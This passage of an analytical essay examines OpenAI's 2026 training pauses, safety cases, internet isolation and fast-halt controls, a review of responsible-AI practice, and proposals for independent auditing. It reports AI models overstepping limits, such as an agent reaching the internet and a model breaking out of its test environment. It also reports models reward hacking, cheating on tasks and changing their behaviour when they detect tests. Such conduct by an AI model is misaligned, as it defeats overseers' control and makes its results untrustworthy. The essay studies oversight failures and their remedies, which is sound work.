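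OpenAI permanently stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company did not announce this until 23 October. By then it had barred internet access from frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

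| When in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| June | Introduced a test that imitates real use | Risky behaviour that tests had missed |
| July | Paused access to a model and built new evaluations | Misconduct in internal use |
| August | Paused some training and extended monitoring | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training again and took it offline | An agent's access to the internet |
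| 28 September | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about the model |

The delay in the last row is the only change that didn't follow a failure of the company's tests or controls. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. But the decision came a week after the September incident, when staff were presumably looking for such behaviour.

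The table probably exaggerates the role of incidents. A company has to explain why it stopped training, but nobody asks it to explain a loophole that an engineer closed after reading about it. Research also influenced what OpenAI did after each incident. For example, detectors that monitor a model's internal activity depend on years of interpretability research. The incidents mainly determined when the company was willing to pay for such measures.

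### Safety cases and vetoes

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

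*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines in more detail. Before a run, staff use agents to find and repair training tasks that a model could hack, and they track whether models notice they are being tested and change their behaviour. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The leader responsible for the run is judged on its safety in performance reviews.

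The vetoes give safety staff more authority than before. Under OpenAI's older policy for managing severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards and leadership can reject its advice.

Still, a veto is useful only if somebody notices the flaw. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a false assumption. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three rely on the same description of the network, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance may be little better than 50%. A dissenting report should help if it is written by someone who can inspect the network themselves and whose job is to doubt the description.

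By November, OpenAI had turned some of these ideas into routine controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers research, internal use and public release separately. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls would limit the damage from a hack even if nobody understood why the model had attempted it.

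### What responsible AI research found

Two frontier labs are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, has a much larger research literature. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. (This is a different Deng from the one who built SimHack.)

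The review found progress. Before about 2022, many developers did not consider fairness or transparency relevant to their work, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative. In more recent studies, companies employ specialists, test for fairness routinely, document their models and use standard software tools for these tasks. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue between the two interviews.

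The same obstacles keep recurring, however:

- **Knowledge.** More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise. In one, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model.
- **Time and incentives.** More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building products. People who wanted to delay a launch often met resistance from management.
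- **Authority and responsibility.** Review boards often had no clear power to change a product. Staff didn't always know who was responsible for documentation, and when several companies contributed to a product, each could see only part of it.

More than 100 studies also found the available guidelines and tools too abstract to apply to a particular product.

If at least 121 of the 161 studies reported a lack of knowledge and at least 121 reported a low priority, at least 81 must have reported both. For the problems described in those 81 studies, at least half of the total, training staff without changing the launch schedule would be only a partial solution.

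The evidence is mostly what practitioners told researchers. It includes 106 interview studies, but only two controlled experiments and three studies that observed people at work through contextual inquiry. People whose job is responsible AI may also overstate how much their employers neglect it, though product managers might well understate the neglect.

Very little of this literature seems to concern reward hacking or deceptive behaviour, and neither is among the review's themes. The closest problems it mentions are chatbots that invent facts or manipulate users emotionally. One reason is that the search used words such as "fairness", "ethics", "safety" and "red teaming", so it could have missed a study of how engineers write reward functions. The other is that most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Deng, Balayn and colleagues list generative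 AI and frontier labs among the subjects researchers have neglected. The obstacles are probably similar for reward hacking, since a launch date puts pressure on every kind of testing, but the review doesn't establish this.

### Three explanations for weak practice

Companies may fail to prevent these problems because their staff don't know about them, because nobody has a remedy that works, or because competition leads them to disregard what their staff know. All three can apply to the same company at once, so it makes more sense to ask which one explains a particular failure.

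Ignorance best explains some of the simpler cases, such as the flawed rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiment. It also played a part at OpenAI, where the September safety case rested on a false belief about the company's own network. The people involved didn't know about that specific weakness, but they clearly knew that models search for such weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the company's safety framework dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. Staff may have understood the new risks long before the framework reflected them.

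Knowing about a problem and having a policy against it doesn't always prevent it. OpenAI had a policy against rewarding models for the content of their reasoning, but some training runs did so by accident, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a community post about a company disclosure in May 2026. This looks like an ordinary engineering mistake, and teaching staff more about reward hacking would probably not have prevented it.

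There is good evidence that companies also lack remedies. IANS reports that in the September incident, the agent still engaged in behaviour that the reward correctly penalised. Jose and Stastny's documents appeared to help but made a model worse. Researchers also disagree about how reliably inoculation prompting works. If Pachocki is right that no satisfactory theory explains how models generalise, no amount of time or authority would let a company guarantee that a model won't cheat.

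This explanation is much weaker for containment. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated risky programs from the internet, removed vulnerable shared services and extended its monitoring. Much of this is standard security practice that doesn't require solving alignment, so OpenAI could have done it earlier if it had been willing to accept the cost and delay.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that knowing about a failure doesn't necessarily change what a company does. It reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before the breach, and that executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. In this case, at least some people at the company knew about the problem and a partial remedy existed, but the release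 schedule took priority. However, large companies receive many warnings, and journalists write about the ones that turned out to be right.

Caution can put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed computing budget would have 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its capacity left for the models' own work, while a rival that skipped the monitoring would have all of it. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later company proposal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act together and for governments to change the labs' incentives.

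OpenAI has an interest in this argument, which makes its own shortcuts look unavoidable and would bind its rivals to the same limits, but the argument could still be right. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause that rival labs would join, though the labs might find it difficult to agree. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

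The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, because OpenAI stopped twice without waiting for anyone else. In a comment thezvi quotes, Joshua Saxe called the August pause the act of "a rational microeconomic actor" and not of enlightened leadership. A model that breaks out of its test environment is dangerous to its developer too, so pausing was also in OpenAI's interest. Reward hacks that make a product look better are a harder test of whether companies act on what they know, because a company that fixes them may lose sales or fall behind on a benchmark.

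The lack of a reliable remedy best explains why frontier models still cheat, while competition and deadlines better explain why companies have been slow to contain and monitor these models. Ignorance probably matters more outside the frontier labs, where fewer people have seen these failures first-hand.

### Auditors and paperwork

Outside pressure could change the incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, proposes that independent auditors verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would need access to confidential information, for example by inspecting training processes and the inside of models and by interviewing staff. They would also examine models that a company uses only internally, which would have been relevant to the Hugging Face breach.

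The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third and fourth levels. Some of the organisations involved, such as METR and Apollo Research, already evaluate models for AI companies. They might gain work from an auditing requirement, but they also know better than most what current access doesn't allow them to see.

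Beaumont reports that AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump in Washington on 29 September 2026, as technology companies faced new pressure to answer for how people can abuse their models.

If governments required safety teams and outside auditors, a company could comply without understanding these failures any better. It could give existing staff a new title and hire an auditor who reads only what the company supplies. Such a rule is a proxy, like a test suite, and a company can satisfy it while missing its purpose. Deng, Balayn and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and see signs of it in responsible AI. They cite older research finding that employers responded to American anti-discrimination law by setting up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even where little had changed. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditing could become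 a "checkbox exercise".

OpenAI's response to existing rules shows how hard it is to tell compliance from improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with new requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers released models and, for some risks, models in internal use. It may be entirely accurate, but a company could write such a document without changing any of the practices it describes, and the Hugging Face breach came less than two months later.

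Paperwork can still be useful. The responsible AI review found that the prospect of regulation led companies to hire specialists and gave staff an argument that managers took seriously. A written safety case also records what a company believed before a run. OpenAI could identify the false assumption behind the September incident because someone had written it down.

Whether knowing about these failures changes what companies do depends largely on whether auditors can question the people who do the work. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company had fired, warn that fear and unclear rules are weakening accountability to third parties.

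Auditors could also test understanding directly by planting flaws, since a new job title or a well-written policy would not help a team find them. Suppose an auditor secretly adds 20 loopholes to a company's training tasks, and the safety team finds 14 of them along with 70 that were already there. If the planted loopholes were as hard to find as the others, the team finds about 70% of what exists, so there were about 100 real loopholes to begin with and about 30 remain. That last number would be too low if the planted loopholes were easier to find, so the auditor should model them on hacks that have previously gone unnoticed.
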